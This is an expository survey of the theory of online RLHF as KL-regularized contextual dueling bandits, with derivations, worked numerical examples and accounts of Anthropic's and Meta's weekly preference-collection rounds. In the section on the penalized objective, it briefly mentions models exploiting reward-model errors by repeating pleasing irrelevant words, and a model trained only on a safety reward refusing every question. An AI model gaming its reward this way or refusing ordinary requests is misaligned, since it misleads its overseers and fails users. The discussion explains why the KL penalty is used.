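# KL-Regularized Contextual Dueling Bandits as a Theory of Online RLHF

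## The model: prompts, responses, comparisons and a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. Labelers compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training shifts the model toward the kind of answer they prefer. In online RLHF, the model generates these answers while it is still in training, so each new batch of judgments covers the model's current output.

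The KL-regularized contextual dueling bandit is a mathematical model of this process. It treats a prompt as a situation, an answer as an action and a comparison as a duel between two actions. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from a fixed reference model. Theorists use it to work out how many comparisons a learner needs before its model is close to the best one, and which pairs of answers it should show the labelers.

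### One round of online RLHF

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons of that model's answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will choose. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Production teams usually keep collecting comparisons and updating the reward model after the first round.

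Online RLHF shortens the cycle. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran it on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt in a batch of 64, the model wrote sixteen responses, and a judge chose between two of them picked at random. The judge was a simulator, a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. After each batch, the team adjusted a second reward model to fit the 64 new choices, then adjusted the language model to earn more reward from it. Their 200,000 training prompts make 3,125 such batches.

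The theory describes the same loop one prompt at a time. In the version that Wu, Yang and colleagues analyze in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), a round goes like this:

1. A prompt x arrives at random from a fixed distribution d₀.
2. The current model writes one response, a¹, and the reference model writes another, a².
3. A labeler reports the winner: y = 1 if a¹ is better, y = 0 if a² is.
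4. The learner refits its estimate of the labeler's preferences to all the comparisons so far.
5. The learner switches to the model that would be optimal if that estimate were exactly right.

Other algorithms differ mainly in where they get the second response and whether the last step adds a bonus for responses whose quality is still uncertain.

In bandit terms, the prompt is the *context*, a complete response is an *action*, and the language model is a *policy* π(a|x), which gives the probability of each response a to a prompt x. In a bandit problem, the learner gets feedback only on the actions it tries. Here, the labeler judges only responses that the model has written, so the choice of responses affects what the learner can find out.

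In the dueling bandit of Yue and colleagues (2009), a learner repeatedly picks two actions and receives a noisy signal of which one is better. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, added a context that changes from round to round. Their motivating application was web search, where a search engine can mix two rankings of the same results and learn from the user's clicks which ranking the user prefers. Such relative feedback is considerably more reliable than absolute scores.

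A language model generates a response one token at a time, but the bandit model treats the whole response as a single action, so the number of actions grows exponentially with the length of the response. The bandit model also assumes that prompts don't depend on earlier responses, which suits single questions better than conversations.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for the KL-regularized problem. They studied three ways of getting data. In *offline* learning, the learner has only a fixed set of comparisons, so its results depend on coverage, meaning how well those comparisons constrain the rewards of responses that other policies would generate. In *online* learning, it gathers comparisons as it goes, on responses from policies it chooses. In *hybrid* learning, it starts from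 an existing dataset and adds to it.

### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison carries one bit of information. To get from such bits to something a policy can maximize, most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,a), and that a beats b with probability

P(a beats b | x) = exp(r(x,a)) / [exp(r(x,a)) + exp(r(x,b))] = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)),

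where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 0.5 gives 62%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Papers in this literature usually confine rewards to the range from 0 to 1, so even a perfect response loses to a worthless one about 27% of the time. (Some of the later work drops the hidden reward and allows any table of win probabilities, including cycles in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.)

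The learner estimates the reward by *maximum likelihood*: among all candidate reward functions, it picks the one that makes the observed choices most probable. In symbols, it maximizes

Σ { y·log σ(r(x,a¹) − r(x,a²)) + (1 − y)·log σ(r(x,a²) − r(x,a¹)) },

with the sum running over all comparisons collected so far. Suppose that one response has beaten another in 62 duels out of 100. If nothing else constrains the two rewards, the likelihood peaks where σ of their difference equals 0.62, which puts the difference at log(62/38), or about 0.49. Asghari and colleagues use the same likelihood, but where the theory refits the whole estimate each round, they move the reward model a step along the gradient after each batch.

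These formulas depend only on differences between rewards. If every response to a prompt gained 5 points, the win probabilities would not change, so comparisons could not reveal the shift. The added constant can differ between prompts, so comparisons also can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. They do determine the scale, because doubling all the rewards would make the better response win more often. Algorithms that need specific reward values fix the constant by convention. Xiong and colleagues mention the common choice of setting the reference model's reward to zero, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) builds a "calibration policy" into its objective for the same purpose.

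### The penalized objective

Practitioners keep the trained policy near a *reference policy* π_ref, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, rather than only maximizing the fitted reward. The fitted reward is wrong in places, and a policy optimized hard enough will exploit the errors. Xiong and colleagues give the example of models that repeat pleasing but irrelevant words because the reward model scores them highly. Even a correct reward can leave something out. For example, a model that maximizes only a "safety" reward tends to refuse every question.

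The usual measure of distance is the *reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(π‖π_ref | x) = Σ_a π(a|x)·log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)].

The reverse KL is the average, over responses that the trained policy writes, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under that policy and under the reference model. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. The *forward* KL swaps the two policies and averages over the reference model's responses. If a policy always gives just one of the reference model's many responses, its reverse KL is finite but its forward KL is infinite. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) studies the forward version, while nearly all the theory of online RLHF uses the reverse one. Practical methods don't always follow that theory. Asghari and colleagues penalize distance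 from a moving average of the model's own recent parameters instead of a fixed reference policy, and they put the two distributions in the forward order.

With the penalty in place, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = E_x { E_{a∼π}[r(x,a)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref | x) },

where the outer average runs over prompts from d₀. The parameter η is an *inverse* penalty strength: a small η ties the policy closely to the reference, and a large one lets it move. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use this convention, as do Wu and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues use the same letter for the penalty weight itself, so their η is 1/η here, and a large value in their formulas means a strong penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper behind the widely used DPO method, call the weight β. Hence β = 1/η, so that β = 0.5 means η = 2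 and β = 0.1 means η = 10. Any such number presupposes a scale for the reward, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying η by ten.

A few lines of algebra give the best policy exactly. Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Since r(a) = (1/η)·log exp(η r(a)), the objective for that prompt is

E_π[r(a)] − (1/η)·E_π[log(π(a)/π_ref(a))] = (1/η)·E_π[log(π_ref(a)·exp(η r(a))/π(a))].

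The numerator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution, but it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, so that Z = E_ref[exp(η r)], the average of exp(η r) under the reference policy. Define

π*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(η r(a))/Z.

Substituting Z·π*(a) for the numerator turns the objective into

(1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and the best value is (1/η)·log E_ref[exp(η r)]. Theorists call π* the *Gibbs policy*, after a distribution of the same form in statistical physics. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(η r), then normalizes.

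In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At η = 2, the reweighted values are 0.7, 0.2·e ≈ 0.544 and 0.1·e² ≈ 0.739, which sum to Z ≈ 1.983. Dividing each by Z gives the probabilities in the third column.

| | Reference policy | Best policy at η = 2 | Best policy at η = 10 |
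|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.7 | 0.353 | 0.0003 |
| B (reward 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.013 |
| C (reward 1) | 0.1 | 0.373 | 0.986 |
| Expected reward | 0.2 | 0.510 | 0.993 |
| KL from reference | 0 | 0.335 | 2.219 |
| Regularized value J | 0.2 | 0.342 | 0.771 |

At η = 2 the best policy still gives the worthless response A more than a third of the time, because moving further from the reference model would add more KL penalty than reward. Always answering C earns a reward of 1, but its KL is log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30, so its value is 1 − 2.30/2 = −0.15, which is worse than keeping the reference model unchanged. At η = 10, always answering C scores 0.770, just short of the optimum.

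The optimal policy never puts all its probability on the best response, however weak the penalty. Without a penalty, the expected reward is a weighted average of the three rewards, which is highest when all the weight is on the largest. The unpenalized optimum is therefore deterministic unless responses tie for first place. The KL term prevents this because p·log p has an infinitely steep slope at p = 0, so moving a small enough amount of probability back to A or B lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the expected reward. Every response that the reference policy can write therefore keeps some probability. Wu and colleagues note that with rewards between 0 and 1, optimizing raises or lowers no probability by more than a factor of exp(η). That factor is about 7.4 at η = 2 and about 22,000 at η = 10, so the guarantee is strong only when the penalty is strong. Xiong and colleagues consider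 the randomness an advantage of the KL-regularized formulation, since people want varied output from a generative model.

Comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every reward for a prompt, but the learner does not need to know it. Adding c to these rewards multiplies each reweighted number by exp(η c) and multiplies Z by the same factor, so the Gibbs policy stays the same. The value of every policy rises by c, so the gaps between policies do not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

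Computing Z means summing over all possible responses, which is easy for three responses but infeasible for a language model. Much of the theory therefore assumes a subroutine, the *policy improvement oracle*, that returns the Gibbs policy for any reward.

### Regret and sample complexity

The derivation gives a measure of failure for free. For each prompt, a policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly (1/η)·KL(π‖π*). In the example at η = 2, the reference policy's shortfall is 0.342 − 0.2 = 0.142. *Regularized regret* adds up these shortfalls, averaged over prompts, for the policies that the learner uses over T rounds:

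Regret(T) = Σ_t [J(π*) − J(π_t)].

Regret grows in proportion to T if the learner never improves, and more slowly if its policies approach the optimum. Theorists compare algorithms by how fast their regret grows.

Each duel involves two policies, but the definition of regret counts only the first. Wu and colleagues always take the second response from the reference policy, which adds nothing to the regret however poor that response is. Dudík and colleagues used a stricter definition that averages the regret over both actions, which makes sense for a search engine whose user has to look at both rankings. For training a language model, the looser definition is reasonable if developers mean to release the first policy and use the second only to make comparisons informative. Under that definition, though, a regret bound for RLHF does not guarantee the average quality of the responses labelers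 read.

*Sample complexity* is the number of comparisons the learner needs to find a policy within ε of the optimal value. A regret bound gives a bound on sample complexity, because a policy picked at random from the T rounds has an expected shortfall of Regret(T)/T. If regret grows like √T, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, and reaching ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons. If regret grows like log T, it takes about 1/ε, up to a logarithm. For ε = 0.01, with all constants set to one, that is 10,000 comparisons against roughly 650. Real bounds have constants, some of them exponential in η, so the rates alone don't determine how many comparisons are needed.

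### Realizability and the eluder dimension

No learner can try every response, so it has to generalize from those it has seen, and any guarantee requires an assumption about how the rewards of different responses are related. The standard assumption is *realizability*, which means that the true reward function belongs to the class of functions the learner fits. Proofs often assume that this class is finite, with N members, and give bounds that contain log N. Infinite classes need a covering argument, which replaces the class with a finite set of functions chosen so that every member of the class is close to one of them.

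Realizability is a strong assumption for a neural network trained on human opinions. But without it, no algorithm can guarantee that regret against the best response to its own choices grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021) point out in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*.

The simplest useful class of reward functions is linear. Each pair of prompt x and response a has a known feature vector φ(x,a) of d numbers, and the reward is the inner product ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩ for some unknown vector θ. The plain online version of Asghari and colleagues' reward model has nearly this form, because a linear layer turns the network's last internal vector into a score. But training also changes the layers below it, so the features change too.

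How fast can a learner generalize within a class? Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, introduced the measure that most of these papers use. In the form that Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, adopt, it starts from the uncertainty of a new response given past data:

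U(x,a) = max over R₁, R₂ of |R₁(x,a) − R₂(x,a)| / √(λ + Σ_i (R₁(x_i,a_i) − R₂(x_i,a_i))²).

Here R₁ and R₂ are any two functions in the class and λ is a small positive constant. The ratio is large when two functions match on everything the learner has seen but differ on the new response. The *eluder dimension* is the largest possible total of U² over T rounds, with each round's contribution capped at 1. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the number of times new data can "surprise" the learner. For comparisons, the formula uses the difference in reward between the two responses instead of the reward itself, so the unknowable constants cancel here too.

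With linear rewards, U is at most the length of φ(x,a) after rescaling by the data, which shrinks the directions in feature space that past responses have explored and leaves unexplored ones at full weight. Suppose that λ = 1 and that the responses cycle through d perpendicular directions of length one. The first visit to a direction contributes 1 to the total, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, so the total grows only logarithmically. Ten directions and 1,000 rounds give a total of about 52. A lemma that Xiong and colleagues use shows that, under the same scaling, the uncertainty can exceed one half at most about 23d times, however long training goes on. This is the basis for the rule of thumb that the eluder dimension of a linear class is about d, up to logarithms.

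The eluder dimension can be much larger outside such classes. Foster and Rakhlin observe in their lecture notes, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), that it is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, which is a linear function with its negative values set to zero. They add that the measure can be too pessimistic, and that a different algorithm does better on that class. But a reward model has an enormous number of nonlinear units, so a regret bound that contains the eluder dimension gives at best the shape of the learning curve, not a usable count of comparisons.

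## The first guarantees, 2023: a main policy and a second policy that explores

When Xiong and colleagues published their algorithm in December 2023, theorists had been studying dueling bandits for more than a decade, and many of the algorithm's components already existed. But those theorists had sought the action or policy with the highest reward, with no penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

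### Learning from duels without a penalty

In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009) considered K options and no context. Their learner keeps one candidate and compares it in turn with every remaining option. It drops options that clearly lose to the candidate, and if one clearly wins, that option becomes the new candidate. The expected regret grows like K·log T divided by a gap, the amount by which the best option's chance of beating the runner-up exceeds 50%. Logarithmic growth is slow, but the bound is ten times larger when that chance is 51% than when it is 60%. Language models often write several answers of nearly equal quality, so a bound that doesn't depend on the gap is more useful for them. Without a penalty, such bounds grow like √T.

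Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, made the number of options matter much less by giving each one a feature vector of d numbers and a score linear in those features. Saha explains that an ordinary bandit algorithm fails if it treats each pair as a single action that is rewarded when its first member wins. It would settle on duels between the best option and the worst, so half of its choices would be as bad as possible. Saha's first algorithm instead keeps only the options that might still be best, given the uncertainty in the estimates, and duels the two whose difference in score is most uncertain. Its regret is of order d√T. A more elaborate algorithm reaches √(dT), which Saha proved optimal up to logarithmic factors. Showing more than two options at once and recording only the winner does not improve that rate.

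Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, applied the same idea to policies that produce sequences of actions. Each round, their learner considers a set of plausible policies, picks the pair whose comparison it is most uncertain about, and compares one sequence from each. If the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, its regret is again of order d√T.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes a later bound for linear scores that replaces √T with the square root of the summed variances of the individual comparisons. This bound is tighter when most duels have a near-certain winner. But under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of a comparison lies between 0.197 and 0.25, so the improvement is at most about 11%.

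Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied the offline case, where n comparisons are collected in advance. They fit a linear reward by maximum likelihood and always choose the action with the highest fitted reward. For any n, there are problems where this policy falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, because a rarely compared action can get a fitted reward that is far too high. A pessimistic version, which lowers the estimated reward of actions that the data barely cover, has a shortfall of order √(d/n). At this rate, as with √T regret, reaching an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons.

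### Why Xiong and colleagues changed the target

In all of this work a deterministic policy can be optimal. Xiong and colleagues thought this a poor fit for generative models, whose output should be varied and still resemble their training data. Their example is a model whose outputs are points in the plane, grouped in several Gaussian clusters, with a reward equal to the horizontal coordinate. Without a penalty, no policy is optimal, because a point further to the right always scores higher. With the KL penalty, the optimum is the Gibbs policy, which keeps the clusters, moves each one to the right by η times its horizontal variance, and puts more weight on those that were already furthest right.

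Analyses of policy gradient methods had long used KL terms, but these measured distance from the previous round's policy. With a fixed reward r, t such updates multiply the original policy by exp(tη r), so the original policy's influence fades as training goes on and the learner ends up maximizing the reward alone. Xiong and colleagues keep the reference policy fixed, so the KL penalty is part of the objective.

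### The main policy and the enhancer

Their online algorithm runs for T iterations, each with a batch of m prompts. The reward is linear, with feature vectors φ(x,a) of length at most 1 and a parameter vector θ of length at most B. At iteration t, the learner fits θ_t to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood. The *main policy* π¹ is the Gibbs policy for this fitted reward, with no bonus for exploration.

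A second policy, π², generates the other response in each pair. Xiong and colleagues call it the *enhancer* and use it to make the comparisons informative. They judge the algorithm by the main policy, so the enhancer can perform worse than the main policy.

What makes a comparison informative? Its outcome depends on θ only through the difference between the two feature vectors. If two responses are equally polite, the labeler's choice reveals nothing about how much politeness is worth. The learner therefore keeps a record of the differences it has seen, in the matrix

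Σ_t = λI + (1/m)·Σ [φ(x,a¹) − φ(x,a²)][φ(x,a¹) − φ(x,a²)]ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all earlier comparisons, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty of a new difference z is its length after rescaling by this matrix, ‖z‖ = √(zᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ z). (Double bars have this meaning from here on.)

Suppose m = 1, λ = 1 and there are two features. In each of 99 past pairs, the responses differed by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. Then Σ_t is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. A unit difference in the first feature has uncertainty 0.1 and a unit difference in the second has uncertainty 1, so a comparison along the second feature would now be far more useful.

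The enhancer is the policy π′ that maximizes

Γ(π′) = β·Σ_i ‖φ(x_i,π′) − φ(x_i,π¹)‖

over the m prompts of the batch, subject to the limit

(1/η)·Σ_i KL(π′‖π¹ | x_i) ≤ Γ(π′).

Here φ(x,π) is the average feature vector of the responses that π gives to x, and β is a high-probability bound on the error in θ_t. The left side of the limit is the penalty for moving away from the main policy, and the right side measures how much there is to learn by doing so. The main policy always satisfies the limit, since both sides are zero for it.

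Without the limit, the enhancer could produce nonsense simply because nonsense differs from everything the learner has seen. The limit also bounds how bad the responses that labelers read can be. On average, the enhancer's regularized value is lower than the main policy's by at most twice its uncertainty term. Xiong and colleagues can therefore also bound the stricter kind of regret, which averages over both policies.

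The enhancer is the hard part to implement because a neural network has no simple formula for its uncertainty, so Xiong and colleagues use heuristics in their experiments, such as taking the best of several responses. In their hybrid variant, the reference policy can replace the enhancer when the old comparisons are diverse.

### Splitting the shortfall

The proof starts by separating two reasons why a policy can fall short of the optimum. Let r̂ be the fitted reward, π̂ its Gibbs policy, and Ĵ the regularized objective with r̂ in place of the true reward r. Adding and subtracting Ĵ gives, for a single prompt,

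J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] + Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂).

The first two terms are errors in the fitted reward, one averaged over the optimal policy's responses and the other over the learner's. The last two terms compare the two policies under the fitted reward. Without a KL penalty, π̂ maximizes that reward, so the sum of these two terms is at most zero and the proof can drop it.

With the penalty, the last part has an exact value. Under any reward, a policy's value is a constant minus (1/η) times its KL from the Gibbs policy for that reward. Since π̂ is the Gibbs policy for r̂,

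Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) = −(1/η)·KL(π*‖π̂).

This is the policy-error lemma of Xiong and colleagues. With linear rewards the whole shortfall becomes

J(π*) − J(π̂) = ⟨θ̂ − θ*, φ(π̂) − φ(π*)⟩ − (1/η)·KL(π*‖π̂),

where θ* is the true parameter and θ̂ the fitted one.

In the earlier three-response example, with η = 2, a learner might estimate every reward as zero before any comparisons, so its Gibbs policy is the reference policy. The reward errors then add up to 0.310, the gap in expected reward between the optimal policy and the reference. The KL term subtracts half of 0.335, or 0.168, which is more than half of the error and leaves the true shortfall of 0.142.

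The same equation explains the limit on the enhancer. No policy beats π*, so the shortfall of the main policy cannot be negative, and therefore

(1/η)·KL(π*‖π¹) ≤ ⟨θ_t − θ*, φ(π¹) − φ(π*)⟩ ≤ β·‖φ(π*) − φ(π¹)‖.

The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the bound β on the estimation error. Summing the resulting inequality over the batch gives the condition for being a candidate, so with high probability the optimal policy is one of the candidates. The learner can't identify which one, but it picks the most uncertain candidate as the enhancer, so the optimal policy is no more uncertain than the enhancer.

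That gives the central inequality of the proof. Up to sampling error, the main policy's shortfall is at most

(error in θ_t) × (uncertainty between main policy and enhancer) − (1/η)·KL(π*‖π¹).

The product no longer contains the unknown optimal policy, only a measurable uncertainty that falls as the learner collects comparisons.

### The elliptical potential argument

The determinant of Σ_t shows how long the enhancer can keep finding uncertain directions. With one comparison per iteration, a new difference z multiplies the determinant by 1 + ‖z‖²_{Σ_t⁻¹}. In the example with entries 100 and 1, a unit comparison along the second feature doubles the determinant, while one along the first raises it by 1%.

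The determinant starts at λ^d. After T iterations it can't exceed (λ + TL²/d)^d, where L is the greatest possible length of a difference. Taking logarithms,

Σ_t log(1 + ‖z_t‖²) ≤ d·log(1 + TL²/(λd)).

The right side grows only logarithmically in T, so large uncertainties must become rare. This is the elliptical potential lemma, a standard tool for linear bandits, which Xiong and colleagues apply to batches by averaging over prompts and responses. After about d·log d iterations, ignoring factors logarithmic in 1/ε, the average term on the left is at most a constant, so at least one iteration has an uncertainty of at most a constant.

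A constant is not small, and the accuracy has to come from the other factor. With batches of size m, the error in θ_t is about √(d/(γ²m)), where

γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B))

is the slope of the logistic function at B, which is its smallest value between −B and B. A flat slope means that a large change in reward barely alters the win probability, so each label says less about the reward. To bring the error down to ε, the learner needs batches of m = d/(γ²ε²).

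The main theorem of Xiong and colleagues follows. With high probability, after about d·log d iterations with batches of that size, some iteration t₀ satisfies

J(π*) − J(π¹) ≲ ε − (1/η)·E_x[KL(π*‖π¹ | x)],

with π¹ the main policy of that iteration. The total is about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

With d = 10, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and all hidden constants set to one, γ is about 0.197 and 1/γ² is about 26, so the algorithm needs 36 batches of roughly 26,000 comparisons, or about 930,000 in all. Reducing ε to 0.01 requires a hundred times as many comparisons. Raising B from 1 to 5 increases 1/γ² from about 26 to about 22,600, and later algorithms try to remove this exponential dependence on B.

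The count depends only on the reward's dimension d, not on the number of possible responses or the size of the language model. Xiong and colleagues take this as an argument for training a separate reward model, since judging politeness may require a much simpler function than writing politely. Their algorithm also doesn't need an existing dataset with good coverage, because the enhancer explores what the data doesn't yet cover.

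The theorem guarantees that one of the T iterations produces a good main policy, but it doesn't identify which one. Xiong and colleagues choose among the main policies with a validation set, and the count doesn't include that data. A learner could instead keep the main policy from the iteration where the enhancer's uncertainty was lowest, because the proof relies only on that uncertainty being low.

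### What happens to the KL term

The negative KL term remains in the theorem's final bound, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Xiong and colleagues choose the batch size so that the first term alone is at most ε. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a bandit without a penalty, and it gives the same 1/ε² rate. For one comparison per iteration, they similarly bound the regret by a term of order d√T/γ minus a sum of KL terms, which they don't use. In d and T, this bound matches what Pacchiano and colleagues had proved for plain reward.

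This makes the bound much weaker than it could be. Suppose that the comparisons determine θ to within an error e in every direction, and that the average features of the main policy are a distance u from those of the optimal policy, both measured in the Euclidean norm. The reward error is then at most e·u. The KL is at least u²/2 by Pinsker's inequality, so the shortfall is at most e·u − u²/(2η), which is at most ηe²/2 for any u. Since e shrinks like 1/√n after n comparisons, this bound shrinks like 1/n. Results from 2024 onward use this kind of improvement.

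The count of d²/(γ²ε²) also doesn't contain η, although a strong penalty should make learning easier. By Hoeffding's lemma, the reference policy is at most η/8 below the optimum when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At η = 0.08 it is within 0.01 of the best value, so the learner needs no comparisons to reach that accuracy. For ten features and B = 1, the formula still gives about 93 million comparisons.

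## Collecting comparisons in batches, with and without old data

In much of the theory, the learner updates its policy after every label. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, describes an online loop that adds one comparison per iteration. This is impractical with human labelers, who would have to wait after each label while a reward model and then a language model with billions of parameters were retrained. Developers therefore have people label thousands of pairs from the current model, retrain, and start another round. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm represents these rounds as batches of m prompts. Xiong and colleagues also analyzed a variant for developers who already have a large set of old comparisons.

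### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave crowdworkers new models to chat with roughly once a week for about five weeks. The crowdworkers chose the better of two responses at each turn. These weekly rounds produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. The team also had 44,000 comparisons of responses from its starting model, and 52,000 from a version that wrote several responses (usually 16) and used a reward model to pick the best.

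They did this because their reward model became less reliable at high scores, where it had seen few examples. A policy trained to score highly produces responses in that range, so labeling them supplies the missing examples. Crowdworkers' choices also become harder to predict as the policy improves. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the starting model, but on only 67% of those from the weekly rounds.

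To check that the new data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, though, because a third of the second policy's data came from the best-of-16 version and the crowdworkers had probably become better at the task by the time of those rounds.

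Meta worked on a larger scale. For *Llama 2* (2023), it started with about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets and collected another 1.4 million in 14 weekly batches. It used these to train five successive RLHF versions of the model. Before each new round of tuning, the team gathered comparisons on the latest version, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new labels.

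More recent reports give schedules but few figures for how much data was collected. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a production chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, seven before launch and eight after. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no figures for the amount of preference data that Anthropic collected after its 2022 work. According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody outside the companies knows what share of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people rather than AI.

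If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward class contains the truth, the learner should keep all comparisons from earlier rounds, because a comparison of two weak responses is as valid as one of two strong ones. Meta kept old data for its reward models. It left the public datasets in the Llama 2 mix and saw no harm from them, and it trained the Llama 3 reward model on all the comparisons available at the time. But it trained the Llama 3 policy only on the latest batches. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, and that for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds.

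### The hybrid algorithm

In the hybrid variant of Xiong and colleagues, the learner starts with n_off old comparisons and then runs T rounds of m new ones. Each round, it fits the reward to all the data and computes the Gibbs policy for that reward. For each prompt, it samples one response from this policy and the other from the reference policy. The variant has no enhancer or uncertainty bonus, so the old data has to make up for the missing exploration.

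Their coverage assumption makes this precise. Let

z̄ = E_x[φ(x,π*) − φ(x,π_ref)]

be the average difference in features between the optimal policy's responses and the reference policy's. Let Σ_off be the same record of feature differences as Σ_t, but computed from the old comparisons alone and without the factor 1/m, and let N = mT be the number of new comparisons. The assumption is that, for some α between 0 and 1 and some constant C_cov,

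N^(1−α)·‖z̄‖_off ≤ C_cov, where ‖z̄‖_off = √(z̄ᵀ Σ_off⁻¹ z̄).

The old comparisons must already determine how much better the optimal policy is than the reference policy, to within an uncertainty of C_cov/N^(1−α). They don't have to constrain the rewards of other policies, so Xiong and colleagues call the coverage partial.

The usual case is α = 1/2. Suppose that Σ_off is at least B²I + c·n_off·z̄z̄ᵀ, so that the average old comparison contributes at least a fraction c of what a direct measurement along z̄ would. Then ‖z̄‖_off is at most 1/√(c·n_off). If there are as many old comparisons as new ones, the assumption holds with α = 1/2 and C_cov = 1/√c. (Xiong and colleagues have an extra factor of √d here, which they don't need because z̄ is a single direction.)

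The theorem gives the same kind of guarantee as the one for the enhancer. After about d·log d rounds, with high probability, the policy π_t of at least one round satisfies

J(π*) − J(π_t) ≲ √(d/(γ²m)) + (√d/γ)·‖z̄‖_all − (1/η)·E_x[KL(π*‖π_t | x)],

up to logarithmic factors, where ‖z̄‖_all is the uncertainty given the old and new comparisons together.

The proof splits the reward error at the reference policy:

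⟨θ̂ − θ*, φ(π_t) − φ(π*)⟩ = ⟨θ̂ − θ*, φ(π_t) − φ(π_ref)⟩ + ⟨θ* − θ̂, φ(π*) − φ(π_ref)⟩.

Every new comparison is between π_t and π_ref, so the elliptical potential argument directly controls the error between those two policies, which gives the term √(d/(γ²m)). The learner can't sample from π*, so the error between π* and π_ref depends on coverage. The proof uses the old data only for this second error.

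With equal amounts of old and new data, reaching accuracy ε takes about

(d² + d·C_cov²)/(γ²ε²)

comparisons. The d² part matches the count for the enhancer algorithm, and d·C_cov² is the cost of relying on old data. With ten features and c = 0.01, C_cov is 10 and this second part is ten times the first.

Collecting new comparisons can help even when the old data is already adequate. Xiong and colleagues also have a purely offline algorithm, which lowers each policy's estimated value according to its uncertainty. Its shortfall is at most about (2√d/γ)·‖z̄‖_off, so the final count for the hybrid algorithm doesn't by itself show an advantage. The advantage comes from the new comparisons' effect on ‖z̄‖_all, which isn't included in that count. As π_t approaches π*, comparing it with π_ref becomes almost a direct measurement along z̄, with c of at least 1. If the N old comparisons have c = 0.01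 and the learner adds N of these new ones, the information along z̄ grows from 0.01N to 1.01N, and the bound on the uncertainty falls by a factor of about ten. Xiong and colleagues expect this improvement in many cases but don't prove a rate for it.

They cite Llama 2's 1.5 million old and 1.4 million new comparisons as a sign that their assumption is realistic. These figures support the assumption about quantity, but not the one about coverage. More than a million of the old comparisons came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and may contain little information about how two versions of a chat model differ.

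### The experiments of Xiong and colleagues

Xiong and colleagues tested the hybrid algorithm on Open-LLaMA-3B, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, replaced the human labeler, so its scores served as the true, or "gold", reward. For the offline dataset, a fine-tuned copy of Open-LLaMA-3B generated two responses to each prompt, and UltraRM-13B chose between them. Filtering left 77,000 comparisons.

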